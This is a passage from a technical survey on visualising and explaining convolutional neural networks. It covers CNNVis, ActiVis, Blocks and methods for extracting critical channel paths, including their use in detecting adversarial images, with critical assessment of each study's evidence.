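Liu and colleagues loaded a snapshot of the stuck network into CNNVis. The expert first coloured the lines by how much each weight was changing, and saw that the weights below the top two layers had almost stopped changing. He then coloured the lines by the value of each weight, and saw that the overwhelming majority were negative. Some activation matrices were blank because their neurons had zero activation on every class. The share of such neurons grew from the lower layers to the higher ones.

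A layer's inputs can't be negative, so if nearly all its weights are negative, its weighted sums are mostly negative, and the ReLUs turn them into zeros. A ReLU that outputs zero also has a gradient of zero, so training doesn't adjust the weights that feed it, and the neuron stays at zero.

To fix this, the expert added batch normalisation before each ReLU. For each channel, it subtracts the average over a batch of training images and divides by the standard deviation. (It usually also applies a learned scale and shift, which can be ignored here.) If a neuron's sums on three images are −5, −4 and −3, a ReLU turns them all into zeros. After normalisation they are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the ReLU passes one of them on and the neuron can learn again.

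With this change the network trained successfully and reached an error of 9.43 per cent. One would expect this if the diagnosis was right, but it doesn't establish the diagnosis, because batch normalisation is a general aid to training. Liu and colleagues describe it as a way to speed up training and make it less likely to get stuck, so it might have fixed a run that had failed for some other reason. A more specific test would have been to restart training with fewer negative weights and change nothing else.

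The repaired network differs from the original in both its loss function and its normalisation, and Liu and colleagues report no run with batch normalisation and the original loss. The drop from 11.33 to 9.43 per cent therefore does not show that the hinge loss is better.

The negative weights could have caused the failure, or an earlier problem could have driven the weights negative. CNNVis shows one moment of training, so it can't show which came first. Its first author addressed this in a later system for generative networks. Liu (2018), in the doctoral dissertation *Visual Analytics of Machine Learning Models*, describes how that system shows changes over the course of training and estimates how neurons influence one another to find the root cause of a failure.

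### How good the evidence for CNNVis is

Three of the six experts who advised on CNNVis were co-authors, and the expert team stated the requirements, supplied the network and helped design the case studies, so they were not independent judges. Each of the two case studies follows one expert, with no comparison group, so nobody knows whether another expert with ordinary tools would have reached the same conclusions as fast. The failed run is weak evidence that CNNVis helped, since the same expert had tried other methods without success. But a short script could have printed the share of inactive neurons in each layer, if he had thought to look for it.

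The experts also needed one or two hours to learn the system. Two of them at first mistook a cluster for a single neuron, so they read the patches of its representative neurons as the features of one neuron. Liu and colleagues attributed this mistake to merging many connections into one line. Newcomers will probably make the same mistake, since these specialists made it even after helping to design the visualisation.

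A more serious limitation for tracing paths is that the lines show weights, not each connection's influence when the network processes a particular image. A connection with a weight of +0.8 passes nothing on if the neuron feeding it is inactive. In the extreme case of the failed network, CNNVis drew many lines out of neurons that never activated on any class. Methods that select a path for one image appeared from 2018.

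### ActiVis: choosing which images to compare

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) point out in *ActiVis* that CNNVis users can't feed in their own images. They built ActiVis at Facebook over twelve months, with advice from more than 15 of the company's engineers, researchers and data scientists. Many of these advisers kept collections of test cases they knew well, and wanted to see what the network did with them. They also wanted to compare a single case with a group.

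ActiVis therefore puts both in one table. Each column is a neuron, and each row is either a single example or the average of a subset that the user has defined. The table S has a 1 wherever an example belongs to a subset and a 0 elsewhere, and A holds the activation of every neuron on every example. The averages are then

$$\bar A = D^{-1}S^{\top}A$$

where D holds the sizes of the subsets. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of examples and is roughly that of running the model on them once, so the method can cope with very large datasets.

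User-defined subsets help with the problem of class averages. For instance, separate rows for the dark and light 3s in Rauber and colleagues' house-number network would make the difference between them obvious. But someone has to think of the division first. One engineer suggested that ActiVis should suggest interesting subsets automatically, and Kahng and colleagues list this as future work.

While designing ActiVis, Kahng and colleagues tried adding the variance and distribution for each neuron after one researcher asked for more detail than the average. Other researchers warned that these summaries could also mislead, since they describe each neuron separately and miss patterns across many neurons. So ActiVis also shows every example as a point on a map, placing examples with similar activations close together.

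Users sort the neuron columns by their activation on one chosen row. This is cruder than the similarity ordering in CNNVis but easier to interpret, because a neuron's position shows how its activation on that row ranks against the others.

Kahng and colleagues demonstrate ActiVis with a convolutional network that sorts 5,500 questions into six types. The paper's examples use text or numerical data, although ActiVis also accepts images. Their imaginary user notices that the network often mistakes questions about numbers for requests for descriptions. Many of these begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" She groups all the "What is" questions into a subset, sees no clear pattern in its row, and suspects that the network hasn't learned to tell these questions' purposes apart.

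Three Facebook employees evaluated ActiVis on their own text models, each in a one-hour session that included the introduction. One found that some neurons never activated, and that some very different texts produced unexpectedly similar activations. She decided to change the training settings, but Kahng and colleagues don't report whether this improved the model. Another picked out words that activated the network strongly and might be useful for classification. The evaluation didn't compare ActiVis with other tools. Facebook deployed ActiVis on its machine-learning platform, which suggests that it was practical to run but doesn't show that the users' conclusions were right.

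### Blocks: starting from the mistakes

*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) presents Blocks, a system that starts instead from the confusion matrix, a table with one row per true class and one column per predicted class. Each cell counts the images of the row's class that the network assigned to the column's class. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and Blocks hides them so that the mistakes stand out.

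ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the mistakes in a confusion matrix look like scattered dots when the classes are in an arbitrary order. Alsallakh and colleagues reordered the rows and columns of matrices from several networks so that similar classes were adjacent. Each time, two large blocks contained more than 98 per cent of the mistakes. One block held natural things such as plants and animals, and the other held artefacts such as vehicles and devices. If the mistakes were spread at random, two blocks of equal size would contain only about half of them. Each block contained smaller blocks for narrower groups, such as dogs.

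Reordering can produce blocks even in random data. In this case, sorting the ImageNet classes by WordNet, the dictionary database they come from, gave the same grouping. WordNet arranges nouns in a hierarchy that the networks had not used in training, so the blocks are very unlikely to be an artefact of the ordering algorithm.

Alsallakh and colleagues then asked at which layer a network can tell these groups apart. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of one layer of a trained network and checked how often it put an image in the right group, even if it got the exact class wrong. Early layers separated the broad groups almost as well as the output layer, while narrow groups needed deeper layers. Part of this difference is expected because choosing between two groups is easier than choosing among hundreds. The classifier also shows only that a layer contains the information,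 and later layers may not use it in that way.

The order in which the groups appeared during training supports the same conclusion. In AlexNet, the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, the large blocks were visible after a single pass through the training images, and the smaller ones emerged later.

To find neurons that respond to a particular group, Blocks computes a relevance score:

$$R_G(N)=\frac{Q_{1/4}\big(\{f_N(x):x\in G\}\big)}{Q_{3/4}\big(\{f_N(x):x\notin G\}\big)}$$

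Here $f_N(x)$ is the total response of neuron *N* (a whole channel, in a convolutional layer) to image *x*. The top is the response that three quarters of the group's images exceed, and the bottom is the response that only a quarter of the other images exceed. In GoogLeNet, also known as Inception V1, no neuron in an early layer responded selectively to wheeled vehicles, but some in a later layer did. Some neurons that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, apparently because of a shared pose. No neuron responded selectively to devices.

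Some of these observations led to tests on altered images. In one layer, the neuron most relevant to strawberries detected red objects, and the network often misclassified strawberries that were unripe or shown in greyscale. Converting the validation set to greyscale lowered precision by 60 per cent for fruits but only 3 per cent for wheeled vehicles. This supports the idea that the network relies on colour to recognise fruit, although it doesn't show that this neuron is responsible.

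Alsallakh and colleagues added side branches to AlexNet and retrained it. The branches had to sort images into three broad groups at the first layer and into more groups at each later one. They removed the branches after training, so the final network was no more complex than the original. The share of images for which the correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 19.6 to 13.02 per cent.

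They attribute the whole gain to the class hierarchy. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the branches also send a training signal directly to the early layers, which could help however the classes were grouped. Training the same branches with random groups would have separated the two effects, but they don't report doing this. Still, they used the visualisation to design a change that worked on images the network hadn't trained on. Neither the depth and width comparisons in CNNVis nor the ActiVis sessions produced such a result.

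There is much less evidence for Blocks as a tool. One outside expert, who had built his own visualisations, praised it, and Alsallakh and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a usability study. Blocks shows each layer separately, without connections, so a user can see that a later layer distinguishes vehicles but not which earlier detectors it relies on. Alsallakh and colleagues suggest combining Blocks with CNNVis to address this.

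## 2018 to 2020: selecting the channels that preserve a prediction

Keeping the channels with the highest activations is the easiest way to choose a path for one image, but the prediction does not always depend on those channels. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. When ResNet-101, a 101-layer classifier, processes a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog, its most active channel detects balls and its second most active detects dogs' heads. A conspicuous object can strongly activate its detector even if the network does not use that object to recognise the dog.

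AEVis, a system from several members of the CNNVis team, extracts and draws paths, mainly to compare normal images with adversarial ones. It ranks channels by their estimated contribution to the prediction. For the same photograph, its top five channels do not include the ball detector. Four detect features such as a dog's ears and head, and the other detects white stripes with black edges. The stripe detector puzzled Liu and colleagues until they looked at more photographs and noticed that sheepdogs have a white strip between their dark-coloured eyes.

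The new ranking makes more sense to a person, but this is only weak evidence that it matches what the network does. Dogs and balls often appear together in photographs, so a network could have learned to treat a ball as mild evidence for a dog. Removing the ball channel and checking whether the probability of "Shetland sheepdog" changes would test this directly, but Liu and colleagues rely on the pictures. Other researchers built such a test into the selection by searching for a small set of channels that keeps the prediction the same.

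### Learning a gate for every channel

In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2018) attach a control gate to every channel. The gate is a number that multiplies the channel's whole map, so 0 removes the channel and 1 leaves it unchanged. The method keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only the gates, separately for each image.

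Suppose the original network gives class *i* the probability $p_i$ and the gated network gives it $q_i$. The program looks for the gates Λ that achieve

$$\min_{\Lambda\ge 0}\;-\sum_i p_i\log q_i\;+\;\gamma\sum_k\lVert\lambda_k\rVert_1$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the list of gates in layer *k*. The first term is a distillation loss, named after the practice of training a small network to imitate a large one. It is smallest when the gated network reproduces all the original probabilities. The second term is a sparsity penalty, which adds up the gates and so pushes them towards zero. Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.05. The correct label appears nowhere in the formula, so the method can also extract a path for a wrong prediction.

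The procedure for one image is short:

1. Set every gate to 1 and note the class that the original network predicts.
2. Compute how the two terms change with each gate, and move the gates a small step downhill. Set any negative gate to 0 and any gate above 10 to 10.
3. If the gated network still predicts the same class and the total is the lowest so far, store the gates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 30 steps. If no gates ever preserved the class, reset them all to 1, which makes the whole network the path.

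In the simplest version, the path consists of the channels whose gates end above zero. This cut-off is sensitive to the settings. If a gate has no effect on the prediction, only the penalty moves it. Wang and colleagues use a step size of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, which carries most of each step over into the next. With these settings, such a gate takes 29 of the 30 steps to fall from 1 to 0. After 25 steps it would still be at about 0.17, so stopping there would count a useless channel as critical.

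Wang and colleagues extracted paths for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. In VGG-16, the average path contains 13.51 per cent of the channels, or about 570 of 4,224. The figures for the other two networks come from Wang and colleagues' supplementary material. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Channels on the path | Top-5 accuracy, full network | Top-5 accuracy, path only |
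| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 22.43% | 78.65% | 77.21% |
| VGG-16 | 13.51% | 89.99% | 88.54% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.02% | 92.58% | 89.14% |

Top-1 accuracy is the same with and without the gates only because the program rejects any gates that change the top prediction. The top-5 figures are more informative because they show that the paths also preserve most of the network's ranking of the other classes.

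For comparison, Wang and colleagues removed the least active channels of VGG-16, 2 per cent at a time, until the predicted class changed. This left 88.77 per cent of the channels in place. Removing the channels with the smallest weights instead left 89.23 per cent. Like the sheepdog example, these results suggest that activation is a poor guide to what the prediction needs. But the comparison is not quite fair, because a gate can also amplify a channel up to ten times, which Wang and colleagues allow so that the remaining channels can make up for the missing ones. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from retuning the channels it keeps rather than from choosing them better. The amplification also means that the gated network is not just the original with parts missing. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) re-examined the paths that this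 method selects.

Selecting channels that preserve a prediction tests whether those channels are sufficient for it. To test whether they are also necessary, Wang and colleagues removed them from the original, ungated network. Removing the 1 per cent of each VGG-16 path with the largest gates, about six channels per image, lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.84 per cent. Removing the whole path lowered it to nearly zero.

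These effects are large, but the experiment doesn't compare them with the effect of removing channels that are critical for a different image, which would be a useful control. Some channels, such as basic edge detectors, may be needed for every image. Removing them would ruin any prediction, so we would learn little about a particular prediction from finding them on its path.

Wang and colleagues found separate evidence that the gates vary with the image when they grouped photographs of the same class by their gates. Among photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, one group showed the fish from the side and another showed anglers squatting with their catch. The researchers then asked crowd workers to compare groupings made by different methods for 100 classes. The workers found the groups based on gates more consistent in 52 per cent of comparisons, and those based on the activations of the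 last pooling layer in 22 per cent. The result was close to a tie, at 38 per cent to 35, against an older method that gives every neuron its own gate, but that method needs about 13 million gates for VGG-16.

### Recognising altered images by their gates

Wang and colleagues also used the gates to detect adversarial examples. In the early layers, the gates for an altered image resemble those for the original. In later layers, they increasingly differ from the original's and resemble those of the class the network now predicts.

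To exploit this, Wang and colleagues joined all the gates for an image into one list and trained standard classifiers to tell the lists of normal and altered images apart. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector gives a random altered image a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. With ten training images per class, gradient boosting reached 0.9147 on VGG-16, 0.9345 on ResNet-50 and only 0.7845 on AlexNet. They quote 0.847 for an earlier detector, a figure taken from that detector's paper.

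All of these results are for targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. The target was random and usually quite unlike the true class. When Wang and colleagues changed a prediction from "tabby cat" to "tiger cat", the two paths overlapped so much that the divergence nearly vanished. Attacks that accept any wrong class usually end up with one similar to the true class, so Wang and colleagues left them out of the detection test.

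### One path for a whole class

Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, had the more practical aim of cutting a large network down to a small one that recognises only one class, such as birds. They used a VGG-16 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

For filter *i* and class *n*, they compute the filter's average absolute activation on images of the class. They multiply this by a contribution index, which measures how strongly the class's logit $Z_n$ reacts to small changes in the filter's map $A_i$:

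$$s_i^{(n)}=\overline{|A_i|}\cdot\left\lVert\frac{\partial Z_n}{\partial A_i}\right\rVert_1$$

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute values of the gradient over the whole map. In each of the last six convolutional layers, Yu and colleagues keep the 10 per cent of filters with the highest scores (52 out of 512). They keep every filter in the first seven layers, since these mostly detect colours and edges that all classes share. They also set the constants added to the logits to zero, and do no retraining.

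The reduced network classifies images as belonging to a single class or not. On average, it correctly accepted 98.6 per cent of the images in the class and wrongly accepted 11.0 per cent of the others. The reduction shrank the network from 59.0 to 11.4 megabytes. Keeping fewer than 10 per cent of the filters could make accuracy collapse.

In CIFAR-10, nine out of ten images belong to other classes, so a false positive rate of 11.0 per cent is high for the bird network. Out of 1,000 images, it would correctly accept about 99 of the 100 birds and wrongly accept about 99 of the 900 other images, so about half the images it accepted would not be birds. The "10 per cent" applies only to the later layers. Across all thirteen convolutional layers, the path holds about 35 per cent of the filters.

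Another weakness is that the contribution index ignores signs. If two filters are equally active on cats, one that lowers the "cat" logit scores as high as one that raises it by the same amount. The path for cats may therefore include filters that provide evidence against cats. These filters might help the small network reject other animals, but a drawing of the path would mislead readers about what they do.

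Yu and colleagues describe the paths of different classes as almost exclusive. This is possible with ten classes, because ten sets of 52 filters total 520, only slightly more than the 512 filters in each layer. It would not be possible for ImageNet at the same width, because a thousand sets of 52 filters total 52,000, so each filter would belong to about 100 paths on average. Yu and colleagues list ImageNet as future work.

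### Tracing the largest contributions backwards

*Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) takes its method from software engineering, where a profiler records which instruction sequences a program executes most often. Its "effective path" consists of individual neurons, in the strict sense, and the connections between them, which the researchers call synapses.

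The program starts at the output neuron of the predicted class and works backwards. If that neuron has the value $n_p$, and its inputs $n_k$ reach it through the weights $w_{k,p}$, the program selects the smallest set of inputs *K* that accounts for a given share θ of the value:

$$\min_{K}|K|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{k\in K}n_k\,w_{k,p}\;\ge\;\theta\,n_p$$

This is easy to solve exactly, unlike the search for the best set of gates. The program sorts the products of activation and weight, then adds them up from the largest until the sum reaches the threshold. It repeats this for each selected neuron in the layer below, and so on down to the first layer. In a convolutional layer, it considers only the neurons inside the filter's window. Qiu and colleagues normally set θ to 0.5.

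Suppose a neuron has four inputs that contribute 6, 4, 3 and −3, for a total of 10. At θ = 0.5, the program selects only the input that contributes 6. At θ = 0.8, it also selects the 4. It never selects the −3, because a negative contribution moves the sum away from the threshold. Effective paths therefore leave out inhibition, which matters when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If the contributions are 6, 5 and −9, the neuron's value is 2, and the path again contains only the 6. That input exceeds the threshold, but on its own it would make the neuron three times as active.

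The rule also works one neuron at a time, without checking the final prediction. However, Qiu and colleagues report that accuracy drops as soon as they start deactivating parts of the path, which suggests that at least some of it is necessary.

The method is much faster than the gates of Wang and colleagues, taking 1.43 seconds instead of 106.4 to extract a path for AlexNet, and 68 seconds instead of 406 for ResNet-50. Effective paths are also easy to combine, because a connection is either on the path or not. The path of a class is the union of the paths of all its correctly classified training images, and the path of the network is the union over the whole training set. With θ at 0.5, the network's path contains 17.2 per cent of the connections in VGG-16 and 41.7 per cent in Inception-v4, a later relative of Inception V1.

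Qiu and colleagues call these values similar to those for the gates, but one set gives percentages of channels and the other gives percentages of links. If a path contains 13.5 per cent of the channels in each of two neighbouring layers, the links between those channels are only 1.8 per cent of all the links between the two layers.

The Jaccard coefficient measures how similar two class paths are. It is the number of connections the paths share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the average is about 0.5. The digit 1 has the most distinctive path, with an average of about 0.35, while the coefficient between 5 and 8 reaches 0.6, presumably because they look alike.

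For ResNet-50, Qiu and colleagues merged the paths of one ImageNet class after another. The merged path grew quickly over the first 50 classes and more slowly afterwards, which they attribute to ImageNet having about 100 basic categories. The slowdown is weak evidence for that explanation, because it occurs when merging almost any overlapping sets, as each new set has fewer connections left to add.

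### What detection says about a path

An adversarial image should fit badly into the path of the class the network predicts for it. Qiu and colleagues measure this fit as the fraction of the image's connections that also belong to the class path. In LeNet, the fraction was almost always 1 for normal images not used to build the paths, and mostly below 1 for adversarial images.

For larger networks, the method computes the fraction separately for each layer. It also traces a second path from the class with the second-highest score. In an adversarial image, this is often the true class, so the second path fits unusually well. The detector subtracts a weighted sum of the second path's fractions from a weighted sum of the first path's fractions.

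For untargeted attacks, where any wrong class counts as success and which Wang and colleagues had left out, the AUC was 0.92 to 0.95 on LeNet. On ImageNet it was mostly 0.85 to 0.86 for AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 for ResNet-50, with a low of 0.82 for an attack that repeatedly changes all the pixels. A targeted attack on AlexNet was easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.94. This simple detector did better than the best gate-based one, except on random images and images with a conspicuous adversarial patch. It also worked on kinds of attack missing from its training data. The attacks in both papers were designed to fool the classifier, but a real attacker could try to fool the detector too.

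Two further results limit what successful detection can show about the path. For AlexNet, detection accuracy stopped improving for nearly all attacks once Qiu and colleagues had traced the last three layers, which are the fully connected ones. The part of the path in the convolutional layers added almost nothing, so successful detection doesn't validate that part. Detection was also about equally good for values of θ from 0.5 to 1.0 and only slightly worse at 0.3, where the path was a tenth of its size at 1.0. Paths of very different sizes can therefore be used for detection, although drawings of the smallest and largest would look nothing alike.

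### The selection problem in AEVis

AEVis states the goal more directly. From the set *N* of all neurons, it should find the subset $N_s$ that best achieves

$$\min_{N_s\subseteq N}\big(p(x)-p(x;N_s)\big)^2+\lambda|N_s|^2$$

where $p(x)$ is the original prediction for image *x* and $p(x;N_s)$ is the prediction when only the subset is active. The first term keeps the prediction the same, and the second keeps the subset small.

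An exact search is infeasible because even if the program chooses whole channels instead of neurons, a layer of 256 channels has about 10⁷⁷ subsets. Liu and colleagues therefore solve a separate problem for each layer, leaving all the other layers complete, and then combine the selections. This makes the search much smaller, but the method doesn't guarantee that the selections will preserve the prediction together, and small losses in each layer could add up over 101 layers.

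Next, they relax the choice. Each channel *j* gets a score $z_j$ that can be anything from 0 to 1 and that multiplies the channel's activation, like a gate that can't amplify:

$$\min_{z_j\in[0,1]}\big(p(x)-p(x;\mathbf z)\big)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_j z_j\Big)^2$$

A program could solve this step by step, but it would have to compute gradients through the whole network at every step. Liu and colleagues compute them once and use a Taylor approximation, which treats the prediction as a straight-line function of the activations:

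$$p(x)-p(x;\mathbf z)\approx\sum_j(1-z_j)\,q_j,\qquad q_j=\mathbf a_j\cdot\frac{\partial p}{\partial\mathbf a_j}$$

Here $\mathbf a_j$ holds all the activations in channel *j*, so $q_j$ is activation times gradient, summed over the map. It estimates how much the prediction would drop if the channel were removed. The estimate is accurate for small changes, but removing a channel is usually a large change.

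Writing *q* for the sum of all the $q_j$, the problem becomes

$$\min_{z_j\in[0,1]}\Big(q-\sum_j q_jz_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j^2$$

which is the same as the matrix expression in the paper, apart from a constant. Liu and colleagues solve it numerically. The form of the solution follows from a short derivation that is not in their paper. If a score lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative with respect to that score must be zero at the minimum, which gives

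$$z_j=\frac{q-s}{\lambda}\,q_j,\qquad s=\sum_k q_kz_k$$

Because the fraction is the same for every channel in the layer, every score strictly between 0 and 1 is proportional to activation times gradient. If *q* is positive, channels whose product is zero or negative get a score of 0, and channels for which the formula would give more than 1 get exactly 1. Within a layer, the optimisation ranks the channels just as a simple attribution score would, except for ties at 0 and 1.

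The penalty also changed, from the square of the summed scores in the relaxed problem to the sum of the squared scores after the Taylor step. The original penalty is the same for one channel with a score of 1 as for two channels with scores of 0.5. The new penalty is half as large for the two channels, so it favours spreading the scores out, whereas selection requires concentrating them on a few channels.

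Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 divided by the square of the number of channels, which is about 0.011 for three channels. If the channels' products are, for example, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1, the sum of squares gives scores of 0.95, 0.47 and 0, and the first is twice the second, as the derivation requires. The original penalty would give 1, 0.17 and 0. It would generally come much closer to a clean selection, because it would leave at most one channel with a score between 0 and 1 unless two products were exactly equal.

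AEVis can also extract one path for several images by adding up the prediction errors over the set. The path for a photograph of a panda's face included channels for faces, eyes, ears and black dots. The path for a set that included whole pandas also had a channel for the black-and-white body. The path for a single image can therefore omit channels that are important for the class if the image doesn't show the relevant part of the animal.

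### Why one image can have several paths

All of these methods produce one path, but more than one path may be equally good. Suppose a prediction depends on two channels with activations *a* and *b*:

$$p=\min(1,\;a+b),\qquad a=b=1$$

The prediction is 1, and removing either channel alone doesn't change it. As with the two "husky" channels that each added 5 to the score, either channel is sufficient on its own, so there are two minimal paths that share no channels.

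The extraction rules handle this case differently. For the control gates, the settings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all preserve the prediction and incur the same penalty. Both gates start at 1 and receive identical adjustments, so they end up near 0.5 and both channels count as critical. The effective-path rule, applied to the sum of 2 with θ at 0.5, selects only one channel, whichever is sorted first. The Taylor step in AEVis selects neither. Because the sum is well above 1, a tiny change in *a* or *b* has no effect, so both gradients are zero.

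Similar cases occur in trained networks. In a second paper titled *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 and extracted two paths for one image of a deer. The paths were almost equally good, as their objective values differed by less than 0.127. Each path contained a different channel that detected a deer's head. Because this is one image in one small network, it doesn't show how common the problem is.

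The ambiguity is a serious problem when comparing paths. If two similar images share two equally good paths, the program may pick one for the first image and the other for the second. The drawing then shows a difference that is only an accident of the selection. Cao and colleagues blame this for the first AEVis's failure to detect where the path of an adversarial image joins that of the class it is mistaken for.

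Their remedy is to prefer paths that share channels. They extract the paths one image after another, and for image *i* they solve

$$\min_{\mathbf z^i\in[0,1]^n}\big(p(x^i)-p(x^i;\mathbf z^i)\big)^2+\lambda|\mathbf z^i|+\gamma\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lVert\mathbf z^j-\mathbf z^i\rVert_2$$

The last term penalises the distance between the new path and each earlier path. The size penalty is now the plain sum of the scores, as in the method of Wang and colleagues, and the program learns the scores in repeated small steps instead of using the Taylor approximation. Cao and colleagues first tried to optimise the paths of all the images together, but found it difficult to preserve every prediction that way.

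In the two-channel example, the remedy works as intended. If the first image has the path {*a*}, the second image also gets {*a*}, because {*b*} is no better and now carries a penalty. The drawing then correctly shows that the same channel can support both predictions. But the same penalty applies when the paths are not equally good. The distance between the scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) is √2, or about 1.41. If {*b*} is better for the second image by less than 1.41γ, the program still chooses {*a*}, and the drawing shows a similarity that the penalty created. The result also depends on the order of the images, because the first gets its own best path and later paths are penalised for differing from earlier ones.

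Cao and colleagues' quantitative test can't distinguish between these possibilities. Since nobody knows the true paths, they counted how often their method produced the pattern they expected. They expected the path of an adversarial image to move steadily away from that of the original image over the last eight layers, relative to its distance from the path of an image of the wrongly predicted class. They tested ResNet-101 on 100 classes and compared each adversarial image with the image of the wrong class whose path was most similar. The pattern appeared in 4.2 per cent of cases with the new method and 1.1 per cent with the control gates. Low rates are not surprising, because the test requires eight consecutive increases. But the test assumes that the pattern is real and that producing it more often is better, so the score would rise even if the penalty itself produced some of the pattern.

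Applying the penalty to unrelated images would be a useful control. If their paths come to overlap as much as those of an original and its altered copy, the overlap is not evidence of a shared computation. Another control would be to extract the path of one image many times without the penalty, from different starting points. A difference between the paths of two images would then count only if it were larger than the differences among these repeated extractions.

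## 2018 to 2023: comparing the paths of normal and adversarial images

A path drawn for one image is hard to judge without another path to compare it with. Adversarial examples provide this comparison, because the paths of a panda photograph and its altered copy start out almost the same but lead to different classes, such as "panda" and "monkey".

Liu and colleagues designed AEVis with two experts from the team that won the adversarial attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. One wanted to know whether the paths diverge at a few critical points or gradually, layer by layer. The other also wanted to compare the altered panda with ordinary monkeys, to see how such different images end up in the same class. Qiu and colleagues used effective paths to detect adversarial images, which doesn't require answering either question.

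### Layers, channels and neurons in the first AEVis

The 2018 version of AEVis has one view for layers, one for channels and one for neurons. A diagram of all 101 layers of ResNet-101 would be a long, thin strip, so the program picks about 50 layers or groups of layers, taking into account how much the paths differ there. It arranges them in rows, like the weeks on a calendar, and chooses the row breaks by minimising

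$$\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\big(e_i+\lambda c_i\big)$$

where $e_i$ is the empty space at the end of row *i*, and $c_i$ records whether the break cuts through one of the network's building blocks. The breaks affect only the layout.

Each layer has a dot whose horizontal position shows how similar the activations of the normal and altered images are. The program computes the cosine similarity for each pair of images and averages over the pairs. A dot at the right edge means a similarity of 1. Because cosine similarity ignores overall strength, an attack that halved every activation in a layer wouldn't move the dot. The average also hides any differences among the pairs. Users can switch to the Jaccard coefficient, which compares only which channels are on each path.

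The channel view resembles an Euler diagram made of rectangles. It separates the channels on only one path from those on both, and groups similar channels with K-means. Each group appears as a stack of small rectangles whose height grows with the logarithm of the group's size. A group of ten channels gets two rectangles and a group of a hundred gets three, so large groups look smaller than they are. The colour shows a group's average importance or activation, and this average can hide one critical channel among many weak ones.

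In the neuron view, a heat map shows where in the image a channel responds. CNNVis used image patches to show what a channel detects, but from about the tenth layer of ResNet-101 onwards, every pixel can influence every neuron, so the patch would be the whole photograph. AEVis instead intervenes on the photograph, leaving the network unchanged. It covers one 8 × 8 patch at a time, recomputes the activation and darkens the parts of the photograph that make little difference. The heat map for one channel showed that it detected a panda's head, not the whole animal.

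### Rivers and tracing

The experts found the dots unintuitive, and a dot can compare only two paths. In the 2020 version, Cao and colleagues replaced the dots with curves that run through the layers like the arms of a river, with one curve each for the normal panda, the altered panda and a monkey. Curves that are close together represent similar paths, but their width is constant and has no meaning. The distances between curves are based on the channels' scores on the paths, whereas the dots were usually based on activations.

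Three distances don't generally fit on one line. Call the distance between the panda and monkey paths $d_1$, and the distances from the altered panda's path to these two $d_2$ and $d_3$. AEVis draws the outer curves $d_1$ apart, up to a scale factor, and places the altered panda's curve between them so that the ratio of $d_2$ to $d_3$ is correct. Its distance from the panda's curve is therefore

$$x=d_1\cdot\frac{d_2}{d_2+d_3}$$

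If $d_1$ is 10, the curve runs exactly halfway whether the other two are both 5 or both 50, so the drawing looks the same even though, at 50, the altered panda's path is unlike either of the others. The curves can also converge just because the panda and monkey paths have become more alike. The shared-channel penalty makes the paths more alike before AEVis draws them.

A treemap of nested rectangles replaces the Euler-style view. Channels shared by several paths sit inside the largest path's rectangle, as close as possible to the other paths' rectangles. The fill height of a rectangle can show how much a channel's activation differs between two images. AEVis takes the maximum over a channel's whole map as its activation, so the difference is zero if an attack hides one of a panda's ears but the other ear still activates the ear detector just as strongly.

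The filling can also show contribution, which lets the expert trace a response back through earlier layers. The program solves nearly the same problem as in path extraction, but tries to preserve the activation *f* of a chosen channel instead of the prediction:

$$\min_{\mathbf z\in[0,1]^n}\big(f(x)-f(x;\mathbf z)\big)^2+\lambda|\mathbf z|$$

Here **z** holds the scores of the channels in an earlier layer. The full version also penalises differences between images. At first this ranked irrelevant channels highest, because the chosen channel was also responding to other things in the photograph. Cao and colleagues therefore let the expert mark an area, and the program considers only the corresponding neurons. In their example, this moved the channel they considered relevant from third place to first. The search takes about five seconds, but its result depends on where the expert draws the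 boundary.

### The panda and the cannon

The case studies use 1,000 photographs from the 2017 contests, each with one altered copy. ResNet-101 classified 96.3 per cent of the originals correctly, but only 0.9 per cent of the copies. One of the experts chose a photograph of a panda whose altered copy the network mistook for a guenon monkey. In the 2018 study he added ten more panda photographs whose copies the network also mistook for guenons, so that each path represented eleven images.

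The dots stayed near 1 in the early layers, dropped sharply at one layer and then slid to 0. At the layer where they dropped, the channel that lost the most activation detected black patches like a panda's ears. In the next layer, a detector for panda faces also lost activation. Meanwhile, a detector for monkey faces responded to the top right corner of the altered image, where a dark strip lies between two lighter ones.

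In the 2020 study, the same expert used the tracing tool on the same photograph. He traced the ear detector back to a channel for black-and-white boundaries, which responded to the normal panda but not to the altered one. He repeated the analysis from two deeper layers, reached the same channel each time, and concluded that he had found the root cause. He traced the monkey-face detector back to a channel for animal eyes, which was active on a small eye-like spot in the altered image.

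For the comparison with monkeys, AEVis sampled ten guenon photographs and used the one whose path was closest to that of the altered panda. This choice makes the two paths more likely to appear to merge.

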